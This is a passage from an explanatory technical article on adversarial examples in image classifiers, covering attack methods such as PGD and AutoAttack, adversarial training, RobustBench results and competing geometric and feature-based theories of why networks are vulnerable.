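# How training data, architecture and loss shape adversarial robustness

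## What is an adversarial example, and what would explain one?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong, though a person would still judge it the same. Typically, an attacker adds a faint pattern to a photograph, too faint for the eye to notice, and a neural network that had labelled the picture correctly now gives it another label, often with high confidence. Christian Szegedy and colleagues described the effect in a paper published in 2014. Simple linear models, convolutional networks and vision transformers all have this weakness. Researchers have since attributed it to the geometry of high-dimensional data, brittle patterns in the training images, the way networks pack information into their layers, and the near-linear functions that networks compute. They agree far more on how to measure the weakness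 than on what causes it.

### Classifiers, budgets and robust accuracy

An image classifier takes a list of pixel values x and returns one score, or logit, for each class. The network predicts the class with the highest logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Training needs a loss L(θ, x, y), a number that is large when the network with weights θ does badly on an input x whose correct label is y. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. Gradient descent computes the direction in weight space along which the loss rises fastest (the gradient), moves the weights a small step the other way, and repeats. Standard training uses gradient descent to reduce the average loss on unaltered examples. An attacker instead holds the weights fixed and uses the gradient with respect to the input to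 change the input so that the loss rises.

The perturbation budget, ε, is the maximum distance the input may move, as measured by a norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the usual ℓ∞ budget is 8/255, which lets each pixel value change by up to eight of its 256 brightness levels, about 3% of the range.

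*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto et al., 2026) gives the standard definition, in which x′ is an adversarial example for a classifier f if it lies within ε of x and f(x′) differs from f(x). In a targeted attack, f(x′) must also equal a class the attacker chose. The definition uses the budget ε in place of a person's judgment that x and x′ look the same. This is a crude proxy, because a slight rotation of a picture can exceed any small ℓ∞ budget without changing what the picture shows.

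Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly under every change within the budget. Nobody can try every change, so researchers run strong attacks and count the inputs that the model still classifies correctly. As Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) note in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, the result is an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a better attack may make the model misclassify some of those inputs.

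### Attacks, and why weak ones flattered defences

The simplest attack that uses gradients, the fast gradient sign method, takes one step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, keep only its sign, and move every pixel by ε in that direction. The method is designed to be fast and, according to *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), does not look for the smallest perturbation that causes a misclassification.

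Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps. It starts at a random point inside the budget, steps by α in the direction of the gradient's sign, and, if the step has left the allowed region, moves back to the nearest point inside it:

x(t+1) = Π[ x(t) + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x(t), y)) ]

where Π is that return to the allowed region. An attacker repeats this for tens of steps and from several random starts. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran PGD from 100,000 starting points around single images. The runs ended at widely separated perturbations, but the loss values at the end were nearly the same. From this they conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do much better.

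PGD can still fail badly for reasons unrelated to robustness. The cross-entropy gradient shrinks as the probability of the correct class approaches 1. If the correct logit leads the others by 10, the other classes share a probability of about 0.00005, and the gradient is small but usable. Multiplying every logit by ten leaves the classifier's decisions unchanged, but it shrinks that shared probability to about 10⁻⁴⁴, and the computer's arithmetic rounds the gradient to practically nothing. PGD then has no direction to follow, and the image appears safe. A defence masks the gradient when it makes the gradient useless for finding the perturbation but leaves the classifier as easy to fool as before.

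*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) shows how PGD can fail against a published CIFAR-10 defence. In the original model, the gradient was zero for almost every pixel, and 100 steps of PGD achieved little. Dividing the logits by a constant was enough to make the attack work. The paper identifies PGD's fixed step size as another cause of failure, because it leaves the loss stuck on a plateau after a few iterations.

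Their remedy, AutoAttack, is a bundle of four attacks with no settings for the user to tune:

- two versions of PGD that halve their own step size when progress stalls and restart from the best point so far. One climbs the cross-entropy loss, the other a ratio of differences between logits, which does not change when someone rescales the logits;
- FAB, an existing attack that also uses the model's internals;
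- Square Attack, which uses no gradient at all and only queries the model, up to 5,000 times.

Croce and Hein ran the attack bundle on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases, it produced a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models the drop was more than ten percentage points. Many of those papers had tested in good faith with PGD or a weaker attack, so a robustness figure means little without the name of the attack used to measure it.

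The mix of attacks also works as a diagnostic. If the gradient-free attack breaks images that the gradient-based ones don't, the gradients were misleading. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, a 2026 paper on low-compute robust training, reports a more reassuring result. Its CIFAR-10 models keep about 50.5% robust accuracy, and the rest of AutoAttack breaks no images that the two PGD variants missed.

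### Training against the worst case

The most successful defence puts the attack inside the training loop. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a min-max problem:

minimise over θ the average, over training pairs (x, y), of [ max over δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximisation is the attacker's problem and the outer minimisation is the trainer's. In adversarial training, the trainer runs PGD on each batch of images against the current weights, replaces the images with their perturbed versions, and takes an ordinary gradient step on those. If the inner maximum is small enough for an input, no perturbation in the budget can fool the model there. PGD only approximates that maximum, so a stronger attack may still fool a model that resists PGD.

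The 46% robust accuracy that Mądry and colleagues reported for their best CIFAR-10 network has held up rather well. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that scores defences with AutoAttack and records stronger attacks where someone has found them, lists that model at 44.04%. The leaderboard's figures as of April 2026 give an idea of the progress since, along with an entry for ImageNet (photographs in a thousand classes) from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a study of how much clean accuracy models lose when they are made robust.

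| Test set and ℓ∞ budget | Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard training | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | best on the board | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | best on the board | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | best under AutoAttack | 78.80% | 62.12% |

The best CIFAR-10 entry, a very wide convolutional network trained with 300 million extra synthetic images, still misclassifies about a fifth of the images it normally gets right after adversarial changes of 3% in brightness. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, RobustBench's leading model misclassifies more than two fifths of such images. The ImageNet figure probably overstates robustness slightly. It comes from a network with an add-on called MeanSparse, and the AutoAttack scores of MeanSparse models on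 the CIFAR leaderboards fell after attacks targeted the add-on. By June 2026 a different network of the same family led the ImageNet ranking, according to *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026).

Robust models are also less accurate on ordinary images. Bunzel compared 184 of them with standardly trained models of the same or a closely related architecture and found an average gap of 3.5 to 17.5 points, depending on the dataset and perturbation budget. About half of those matches were approximate; with exact matches only, the range is 4 to 14 points. Bunzel also notes that the newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so the board may lag behind the field. Even so, the problem does not seem close to solved. Salvatore and colleagues point out that the perturbations that defeat these networks do not fool people.

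### The linear explanation

Goodfellow and colleagues used a dot product to explain why such small changes can matter. Take a linear score s(x) = w·x + b, with one weight per pixel value. A perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ. If no pixel value may change by more than ε, the perturbation that raises the score most is δ = ε·sign(w), which moves each value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign. The score then rises by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights.

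A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 numbers. If every weight of a linear classifier is +0.01 or −0.01, then ‖w‖₁ = 30.72, and with ε = 8/255 ≈ 0.0314 the worst perturbation shifts the score by about 0.96. If each number changes by the same amount but in a random direction, the contributions mostly cancel, and the typical shift is ε × 0.01 × √3072, or about 0.017. The two perturbations are the same size in the ℓ∞ norm and equally faint, but the first has about 55 times the effect. This is why random noise rarely changes the prediction of a classifier that an attacker can reliably fool.

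The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest ratio between a change in its output and the change in its input. For this linear score, it equals ‖w‖₁ = 30.72 when we measure input changes in the ℓ∞ norm. If the score is m away from the decision boundary, no input change smaller than m/30.72 can alter the classification. The same reasoning applies to a deep network, but the constant is much harder to compute.

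Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks, though not linear, are close enough to linear for linearity to explain their adversarial examples, because engineers build them from nearly linear parts that are easy to train. One such part is the ReLU, a unit that passes positive inputs unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. As evidence, they showed that the one-step attack, which treats the loss as linear around the image, works. On handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.25, it raised the error of a simple softmax classifier to 99.9% and that of a deeper network to 89.4%. Training the deeper network on random noise of the same size barely helped (86.2% error), while training it on the attack's own examples cut the error to 17.9%, though this measures resistance only to a one-step attack.

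The account may also explain why adversarial examples transfer, meaning that a perturbation made for one model often fools another. If networks trained on the same task all resemble the same linear classifier, they are vulnerable to perturbations in the same directions. When a deep network and a linear softmax model both misclassified an adversarial digit, they predicted the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. The deep network's agreement with a radial basis function (RBF) network, a deliberately non-linear model that responds only near stored points, was 54.3%.

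*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) later found evidence against the core assumption. It counted the linear pieces that a network's function passes through between an image and its fast-gradient counterpart. The two points lay on different pieces, and there were more pieces in the attack direction than in random directions. The paper calls this a falsification, which seems right for the strict claim that the function is linear between the two points. But neighbouring pieces can have similar slopes, and the count does not measure how much the slope changes, so the looser claim that many small aligned changes add up could still hold.

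A larger gap in the linear explanation is that it does not account for how far images lie from the boundary. The shift of 0.96 in the example above changes an image's class only if the image lies closer than that to the boundary. Suppose the average images of two classes differ by 0.1 in every pixel value, always in the direction of the weight's sign. Their scores differ by 3.07, so each lies 1.54 from a boundary midway between them, and the attack fails on both. If the difference is 0.05 instead, the distance falls to 0.77 and the attack succeeds. The outcome does not depend on the number of pixels, only on whether ε exceeds half the difference per pixel. High dimension and linearity are therefore not enough to explain adversarial examples. Something must also lead the classifier to rely on many faint differences, and the linear explanation does not establish whether that is the data, the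 training algorithm or the loss.

### What a mechanistic explanation has to deliver

Stevinson and colleagues argue that earlier accounts of adversarial examples offer insight but few quantitative predictions about the attacks themselves. We can turn this criticism into a standard for mechanistic explanations. An explanation should trace a causal path from a design choice (the training data, architecture or loss) to the weakness, let us predict which perturbations will succeed before running an attack, and identify an intervention that we can test to see whether it removes the adversarial examples.

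The requirement for an intervention is the hardest to meet, and it separates causes from correlates. Adversarially trained networks differ from ordinary ones in many ways at once, including the features they compute, and any of those differences will correlate with robustness. To find out whether one of them matters, researchers have to change it while holding the others fixed.

The alternative is hardening by trial and error. A researcher widens the network, adds synthetic images or adjusts the loss, runs AutoAttack, and keeps whatever raises the score. This approach accounts for much of the rise from 44% to 74% on CIFAR-10, but it gives little warning of which gains are real. MeanSparse, the add-on that flattens small variations in a trained network's features, lifted the best CIFAR-10 model from 73.71% to 75.28% under AutoAttack. An attack adapted to the add-on brought the figure down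 to 73.10%, below that of the unmodified model. The two other MeanSparse entries on the CIFAR leaderboards also fell below their unmodified models under adapted attacks.

Of the three demands, the linear explanation meets prediction best, because the sign of the gradient gives a specific perturbation that often works. Its causal path starts from a real design choice, the preference for components that are easy to optimise, but has the gap about data just described. The intervention it suggests is a less linear network, which Goodfellow and colleagues tried. A shallow RBF network still misclassified 55.4% of the adversarial digits, although its average confidence in those mistakes was only 1.2%. They also built deeper networks that were non-linear enough to resist the attack, but gradient descent could not fit these well even to the training set.

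## Does the geometry of the data make adversarial examples unavoidable?

The linear explanation leaves open how far a typical image lies from a classifier's decision boundary. In 2018 several groups argued that in a space with enough dimensions, almost every point lies close to the boundary, whatever its shape. If that were true of photographs, no choice of architecture or loss could remove adversarial examples.

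The arguments rest on concentration of measure, a property of high-dimensional spaces. If we pick a random point on the surface of a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions, the squares of its n coordinates add up to 1, so a typical coordinate is about 1/√n in size. For n = 3,072, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, that is 0.018. Nearly the whole surface therefore lies in a thin band around any equator we choose. A hemisphere covers half the sphere, and the same hemisphere extended by 0.05 past the equator covers 99.7% of it. The isoperimetric inequality, a classical theorem, implies that any other set covering half the sphere would cover at least as much when extended by the same distance. So if a classifier gives some label to half the sphere, nearly all the remaining points are within 0.05 of a point with that label.

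### Why a tiny error rate is enough on a sphere

Real image distributions have no known formula, so it helps to start with data that do. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) trained networks to tell apart two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, one of radius 1 and one of radius 1.3. A network with two hidden layers, trained on 50 million points, made no mistakes on 20 million new ones. They then attacked it with a version of PGD that moves a point only along its own sphere, so that the true label cannot change. The attack still found errors on the inner sphere, at an average distance of 0.18 from the starting point. For comparison, the closest pair among 10,000 random points on that sphere was 1.25 apart. In fewer than 100 dimensions, the same attack found no errors.

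Their theorem ties the two facts together. If a model classifies a share p of the inner sphere correctly (at least half), the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most on the order of

Φ⁻¹(p) / √n

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The error region that keeps its distance best is a cap around one pole, and in high dimensions even a cap with 1% of the area reaches almost to the equator. With n = 500 and 99% accuracy the formula gives 0.10. At one error in a million it gives 0.21, so ten thousand times fewer errors only double the distance. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three architectures, the largest with eight layers and 29 million weights. Wherever the error rate was high enough to measure, the distances were close to the best that the theorem allows.

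A robust classifier is still possible, since a boundary at radius 1.15 makes no errors and tolerates any perturbation shorter than 0.15. The theorem rules out robustness only for classifiers with a small but nonzero error rate. One of the three architectures, a network with quadratic units, can represent an error-free boundary exactly, and it learned one with unlimited training data. With a million training points, it got 325 of its 500 coefficients wrong, which left an estimated error rate of about 10⁻²⁰ and many adversarial examples.

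The result transfers poorly to real images, as Gilmer and colleagues found on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Digits vary a lot along a few directions and hardly at all along most others, so a region of errors can lie far out along one of those few directions, away from almost all digits. Gilmer's team constructed a region that holds 1% of the digits and lies at an average ℓ2 distance of 6.59 from a random digit. An ordinary convolutional network with a 0.7% error rate had errors at an average distance of 1.3, about five times closer than the geometry requires.

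### A bound that empties when the data bunch together

A more general theorem needs no assumption about the error rate. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, consider any number of classes on the unit sphere and any classifier that labels every point. Choose a class c whose label covers at most half the sphere. Let V be the highest density of that class, as a multiple of the density it would have if it were spread evenly. Then a random member of the class is either misclassified already or within ε of a point with another label, with probability at least

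1 − V · √(π/8) · exp(−(n−1)ε²/2)

In the proof, the points that the classifier assigns to other classes cover at least half the sphere. By the isoperimetric inequality, at most a fraction √(π/8) · exp(−(n−1)ε²/2) of the surface lies farther than ε from those points. A correctly classified point that no attacker can push into another class by moving it at most ε must lie in this remainder. If the class's density never exceeds V times the uniform density, at most V times that fraction of the class can lie there.

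With n = 3,072 and ε = 0.1, a tenth of the length of the input vector, the exponential is about 2×10⁻⁷, and multiplying by the constant in front gives 1.3×10⁻⁷. Almost every point in an evenly spread class is therefore vulnerable. Even if a class is a thousand times denser than that in places, more than 99.98% of its points are vulnerable.

But V can be far larger than a thousand. At about 7.5 million, the subtracted term reaches 1 and the bound becomes vacuous. Densities this high are easy to reach in high dimensions. In a flat space of 3,071 dimensions, shrinking a region by slightly more than half a percent in every direction divides its volume by 7.5 million. Photographs of one class are concentrated far more tightly than that, because neighbouring pixels nearly match and only certain arrangements occur.

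Shafahi and colleagues also treat the more realistic case in which images fill a cube, with each pixel value between 0 and 1. The choice of norm matters a great deal here. If U is the highest density of the class in the cube, the bound for both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks is 1 − U · exp(−2πε²)/(2πε). At the usual CIFAR-10 budget of ε = 8/255 in ℓ∞, exp(−2πε²)/(2πε) is about 5, so the bound is negative even when U has its smallest possible value of 1. They derive a tighter bound that uses the share of the cube a classifier gives to the class. With ten classes, at least one gets no more than 10% of the cube, and for an evenly spread class the tighter bound is then 91%. This is also a weak result, because 90% of such a class would be misclassified before any attack. Some sets really do grow this slowly in ℓ∞, so the weakness does not come from the proof.

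Shafahi and colleagues also separate the effect of dimension from that of density by replacing each pixel of an MNIST digit with a b × b block of identical pixels. This multiplies the number of dimensions by b² but leaves the task the same. They prove that the perturbation needed to defeat every possible classifier becomes b times longer, as does the image, so the best achievable robustness relative to image length does not change. Networks with standard training still became more fragile at higher resolution, so the added fragility must come from training. With adversarial training, the curves of accuracy against perturbation size stretched by a factor of two each time the resolution doubled, as the theorem predicts.

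CIFAR-10 and digits enlarged to 56 × 56 have nearly the same number of dimensions (3,072 and 3,136) and ten classes each, yet CIFAR-10 classifiers were far easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. Shafahi and colleagues attribute this to density: photographs vary in more ways than digits, so their classes are more spread out and U is smaller. This is plausible, but nobody knows U for photographs, and the comparison shows only that something other than dimension makes CIFAR-10 classifiers easier to fool.

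If images lie on a thin surface inside the cube, U is infinite and the theorem does not apply. Shafahi and colleagues suggest adding a little random noise to every pixel, which gives the class a positive volume, and then attacking the noisy images. U is then finite, but a photograph with noise of up to 8/255 per pixel fills a box with only about 10⁻³⁷⁰⁰ of the cube's volume, so U is still too large for the theorem to be useful unless a class contains around 10³⁷⁰⁰ well-separated photographs. *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (2019) makes the related objection that concentration arguments rely on most of a high-dimensional region's volume being next to its edge, so they fail if natural images sit near the middle.

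### What a robust classifier requires of the data

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, turn the objection about density into a theorem about what the data must look like if a robust classifier exists. They call a class concentrated when nearly all of it lies in a region of very small volume, which helps the defender. This is different from concentration of measure, which describes how quickly sets grow when we extend them and helps the attacker.

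Suppose the inputs lie in an n-dimensional ball of radius 1, at least ε from its edge, and some classifier is robust to ℓ2 perturbations of size ε on all but a fraction δ of the data. Then, for at least one class, all but a fraction δ of its members lie in a set with volume at most C·exp(−nε), where C is the volume of the region that the classifier assigns to that class.

1. Let A be the region that the classifier assigns to the class, and let the core of A be the points whose whole surrounding ball of radius ε lies inside A. A class member that resists every attack must be in the core, so the core holds all but δ of the class.
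2. If we put a ball of radius ε around every point of the core, the result still fits inside A.
3. The Brunn–Minkowski inequality, a standard result about volumes of sums of sets, then gives Vol(A)^(1/n) ≥ Vol(core)^(1/n) + ε·Vol(B)^(1/n), where B is the unit ball.
4. Since A lies inside B, we can replace Vol(B) by the smaller Vol(A). Rearranging gives Vol(core) ≤ (1−ε)ⁿ·Vol(A), which is at most exp(−nε)·Vol(A).

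For n = 3,072 and ε = 0.1, exp(−nε) is about 10⁻¹³³. As with the density above, this requirement is weaker than it looks. A ball of radius 0.9 inside a ball of radius 1 satisfies it, because in 3,072 dimensions almost all of a ball's volume is in the outer tenth of its radius. The theorem therefore excludes data that fill their region up to the edge, but does not rule out most other shapes. Pal and colleagues infer that natural images are probably concentrated, since people classify them robustly.

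Concentration alone does not guarantee that a robust classifier exists, because two classes might concentrate in the same place. The sufficient condition also requires separation. Each class k must have all but a share δ of its members in a set S_k, and at most a share γ of its members may lie within 2ε of the other classes' sets. A classifier can then label everything within ε of S_k as k, except where these regions overlap, and its robust error is at most δ + γ. This bound holds because a member of S_k that is more than 2ε from the other sets can move by ε and still be more than ε from them, so it keeps the label k.

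To show that this escapes the bound of Shafahi and colleagues, Pal and colleagues construct two classes on the sphere. Class 1 lies within 0.1 of a pole P, and a member's distance from P is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 0.1. Its density therefore rises without limit towards P, which makes V infinite, so the bound no longer restricts robustness. Class 2 is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere. A flat cut that separates the cap from the rest is almost perfectly robust for class 2, because most of class 2 lies near the equator.

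The example protects class 1 less well. Since distances from P are uniform, an attacker with budget ε can reach a share ε/0.1 of the class, which is half of it at ε = 0.05 and all of it at ε = 0.1. A variant in the paper's appendix is much more robust. It also concentrates class 2 around the opposite pole, with distances from that pole uniform up to the equator. If the cut runs along the equator, a budget of 0.1 reaches none of class 1 and about 6% of class 2. Data on a high-dimensional sphere can therefore admit a robust classifier, provided that both classes are concentrated and separated.

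These theorems show that a robust classifier exists but not how to find one, and ordinary training may well miss it. Pal and colleagues build one for data in which each class lies near a flat, low-dimensional subspace. They write a new input as a combination of a few training images and take the majority label among the images selected. The method is about 97% accurate on MNIST and guarantees a safe region around each input, which extends much further in some directions than in others. They compared it with randomised smoothing, a standard method that classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes a vote. Smoothing did worse than guessing against attacks of length 0.4 on images scaled to length 1. But those attacks stayed inside the new classifier's own safe region, so the comparison favours the new classifier by construction.

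### How fast errors spread in real image sets

One can estimate whether concentration of measure limits robustness on real data. Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, start from a general version of the sphere argument. If every region that contains at least a share α of the data is extended by ε, the smallest share that any of them then covers is a lower bound on the robust error of every classifier with an error rate of α or more. This assumes that small perturbations leave the true class unchanged.

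The researchers looked for error regions that grow slowly. For ℓ∞, they covered the densest clusters of training images with boxes and treated everything outside them as the error region. For ℓ2, they built the error region from balls centred on training images. They then extended the region by ε and counted how many test images it covered. The table compares the results with robust networks of that time.

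| Test set and budget | Errors of the constructed region | After extending by ε | Errors of a robust network | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ∞, 0.3 | 1.35% | 8.28% | 1.20% | 10.70% |
| MNIST, ℓ2, 1.5 | 1.08% | 2.12% | 1.00% | 20.00% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 14.22% | 29.21% | 12.70% | 52.96% |

The network comes near the geometric estimate only in the first row. With a smaller region on CIFAR-10, errors grew from 5.94% to 18.13% at the same budget. The best network now on RobustBench misclassifies 6.3% of clean images and 26.3% under AutoAttack, which closes much of the gap but is still eight points above the estimate. The estimate is not a lower bound, because the search is a heuristic and a better one could find a region that grows even more slowly. In ℓ2 the growth is already tiny, with a region containing 5.14% of the CIFAR-10 test images growing to 5.83% at a budget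 of 0.49.

Mahloujifar and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no trainable network whose errors look like these regions, but that would be a limitation of networks and training. As far as these measurements go, the geometry of the data allows classifiers much more robust than the ones we have.

### The regions that networks learn

If the geometry of the data doesn't make adversarial examples unavoidable, the cause may be how networks divide up the rest of the input space. Salvatore and colleagues define the perceptual manifold of a class as the set of all inputs, photographs or not, to which the network assigns that class with a probability above 0.9. They hypothesize that these regions extend in so many directions that any image is close to the region of every class.

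To sample a region, they start from an image of uniform random noise and use gradient ascent on the log-probability of the class. They clip the pixel values to between 0 and 1 after each step and stop as soon as the probability passes 0.9. For CIFAR-10, they collect up to a million samples per region and estimate the region's dimension in two ways.

The participation ratio uses the variances λ₁, λ₂, … of the samples along their principal directions:

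d = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

If ten directions share the variance equally and the others have none, d is 10, and if all directions have equal variance, d is the number of pixel values. The other estimate uses the ratio of each sample's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours, which tends towards 1 as the dimension grows. This method underestimates high dimensions unless the number of samples is enormous, so its results for networks are lower bounds.

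| Network | Pixel values | Dimension of a class region | Dimension of natural images of a class |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard training | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 |
| CIFAR-10, most robust | 3,072 | about 250 | about 10 |
| ImageNet, standard ResNet-50 | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 |
| CLIP | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 |

For the standard CIFAR-10 network, the neighbour method gives a participation ratio of at least 500, compared with about 20 for natural images. CLIP matches images with text, so its region for a caption contains all images whose similarity to that caption exceeds a high threshold. The result for a string of random letters was indistinguishable from the results for real captions such as "a photo of a bedroom".

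A toy model links dimension to distance. Let the region be a d-dimensional ellipsoid with a random centre in a cube of D dimensions, and pick a random point in the cube. The difference between two independent random coordinates has variance 1/12 + 1/12 = 1/6. The ellipsoid can absorb the difference only along its own d directions, so the other D − d directions contribute (D − d)/6 to the squared distance. Within its own directions, the point lies about √(d/6) from the centre and the ellipsoid extends to a typical radius R, which leaves a gap if R is too small. The expected squared distance is therefore about

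(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. For D = 3,072, two random points have a squared distance of 512 on average. In the numerical example that Salvatore and colleagues give, the squared distance to a low-dimensional ellipsoid is about 500, and to a full-dimensional one about 50.

Salvatore and colleagues then compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, with robust accuracies from 0% to over 70%. The more robust networks had lower-dimensional regions that lay further from random noise. The squared distance was about 600 for the lowest-dimensional regions and close to zero for the highest. Robust ImageNet networks followed the same pattern. They conclude that networks cannot become robust unless the dimension of their regions falls to roughly that of human concepts, and that even the best networks are far from this.

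For almost all the networks, sampled images that the network confidently classifies as horses look like noise. For a network with 71% robust accuracy, the samples for horse, dog and deer look like those animals, and the regions for these classes have the lowest dimensions (140, 133 and 80). All the samples from a network with 43% robust accuracy look like noise, and its regions have dimensions from 1,397 for dog to 3,016 for frog.

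### Does high dimension explain the weakness or restate it?

The last of those figures fits the hypothesis poorly, because a network that resists attack on 43% of the test images has at least one region nearly as high-dimensional as those of a network that resists attack on none. High dimension therefore does not by itself imply vulnerability to attack.

The toy model has the same gap. An attacker with a budget of 8/255 can move a CIFAR-10 image by a squared distance of at most 3,072 × (8/255)², or about 3, far less than the roughly 50 needed to reach the model's full-dimensional ellipsoid. In high dimension the first term of the formula is small (only 2 at d = 3,060), but the second term depends on the size of the region, which can't be determined from either measure of dimension.

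The participation ratio of 3,060 measures how evenly the samples spread over the directions, not the dimension of the regions. Every one of these regions has all 3,072 dimensions, in robust and fragile networks alike. The network's output varies continuously with the pixels, so an input with a probability above 0.9 has a small full-dimensional neighbourhood where the probability stays above 0.9. The samples begin as uniform noise, which spreads perfectly evenly. With N samples of pure noise in D dimensions, the participation ratio comes to about D/(1 + D/N), which is 3,063 for D = 3,072 and a million samples.

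A million unoptimised noise images would therefore have about the same estimated dimension as the samples from the standard network. We should expect this figure if gradient ascent moved only a very short distance from the noise before the network became confident, and stopped there. At ImageNet's resolution, the estimate for a million noise images would be about 131,000, close to the result for ResNet-50. For standard networks, the high dimension thus seems largely to reflect the fact that a small step from noise is enough, so it does little to explain why. CLIP's result for random letters is also consistent with this interpretation.

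The drop in dimension to about 250 in robust networks is a real change, because those samples have moved far from their starting points. But that distance may itself cause the drop. If a network becomes confident only after a large change to the input, and these changes share a few coarse patterns, those patterns will dominate the variance of the samples. Dimension, distance and robust accuracy would then move together because all three reflect how far an input must move. In favour of the hypothesis, distance alone would not make samples look like horses, so something about the content of the robust networks' regions has also changed.

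Because most test images are not noise, Salvatore and colleagues also measured distances starting from natural images. These distances were slightly smaller than those from noise, and the two correlated strongly across networks. They show this comparison for only one class, trucks, and did not repeat the dimension estimate from natural images. The optimiser may also have missed shorter paths, in which case the true distances are smaller than the measured ones. *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning* (Huang, 2026) distinguishes more generally between whether vulnerable inputs exist and whether a given procedure reaches them.

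The threshold of 0.9 confounds the comparison. Robust CIFAR-10 networks typically give 60–70% to the correct class on test images that they classify correctly, while standard networks often give 95% or more. The threshold therefore selects unusually confident inputs for robust networks but ordinary ones for standard networks. Multiplying all logits by a constant greater than 1 would enlarge every region above the threshold without changing any decisions. A fairer comparison would first rescale each network's logits so that all the networks had the same typical confidence on test images.

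Small regions may also not be enough. They make it hard to push an image into a confident wrong answer, but any loss of the correct label lowers robust accuracy. Shafahi and colleagues noted the equivalent problem for a classifier that may answer "don't know". Such a classifier can escape their theorems, but an attacker can still degrade it by pushing images into the "don't know" region.

The evidence from real networks is only a correlation across 18 models that differ in architecture, training data and loss. None was trained to have low-dimensional regions. Salvatore and colleagues point out that training can change the dimension of a region, unlike the number of pixels. The direct test would be to lower the dimension by some means other than adversarial training, with the architecture and data fixed, and run AutoAttack on the resulting network.

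## Do networks fail because they use brittle patterns in the data?

The linear explanation left open why a classifier would rely on many faint differences between the classes. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues proposed that networks do so because these differences predict the label (*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, 2019). Standard training rewards only accuracy, so a texture too faint for people to notice is as useful as a visible ear if it predicts cats equally well. An attacker can reverse the texture without changing the ear. This would also explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks, since networks trained on similar photographs would tend to learn the same textures.

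### Useful, robust and non-robust features

The formal definitions cover two classes, with label y = +1 or −1. A feature is any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data.

- f is ρ-useful if the average of y·f(x) over the data is at least ρ, for some ρ > 0.
- f is γ-robustly useful if the average of [min over allowed δ of y·f(x + δ)] is at least γ, for some γ > 0.
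- f is useful but non-robust if it is ρ-useful, with ρ clearly above zero, but not γ-robustly useful for any γ ≥ 0. An attacker can then turn its average correlation with the label negative.

For linear features, Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, showed that the attacker's effect is a simple subtraction. If f(x) = a·x/s, where s is the standard deviation of a·x, then

robust usefulness = usefulness − ε‖a‖*/s

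where ‖a‖* is the sum of absolute weights for an ℓ∞ attacker and the Euclidean length for an ℓ2 attacker. A feature is therefore fragile when it varies little across the data compared with how far the attacker can move it.

Goh also found a flaw in the definition. The sum of a robust, useful feature and a fragile, useless one can count as useful and non-robust, even though the data contain no brittle pattern that predicts anything. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, calls the definition vacuous because for every robust feature there is a non-robust function that agrees with it on all the data. The case for brittle patterns therefore depends more on experiments than on the definition.

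### When accuracy rules out robustness

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, had already constructed a data set in which brittle features make high accuracy and robustness incompatible. Each example has a label y, equally likely to be +1 or −1, and two sorts of feature:

- one strong feature x₁, which equals y with probability p = 0.95 and −y otherwise;
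- d weak features, each drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1.

With d = 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03, the sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51.2% of the time. But the average of these features has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.87% of the time. A classifier has to use the weak features to exceed 95% accuracy.

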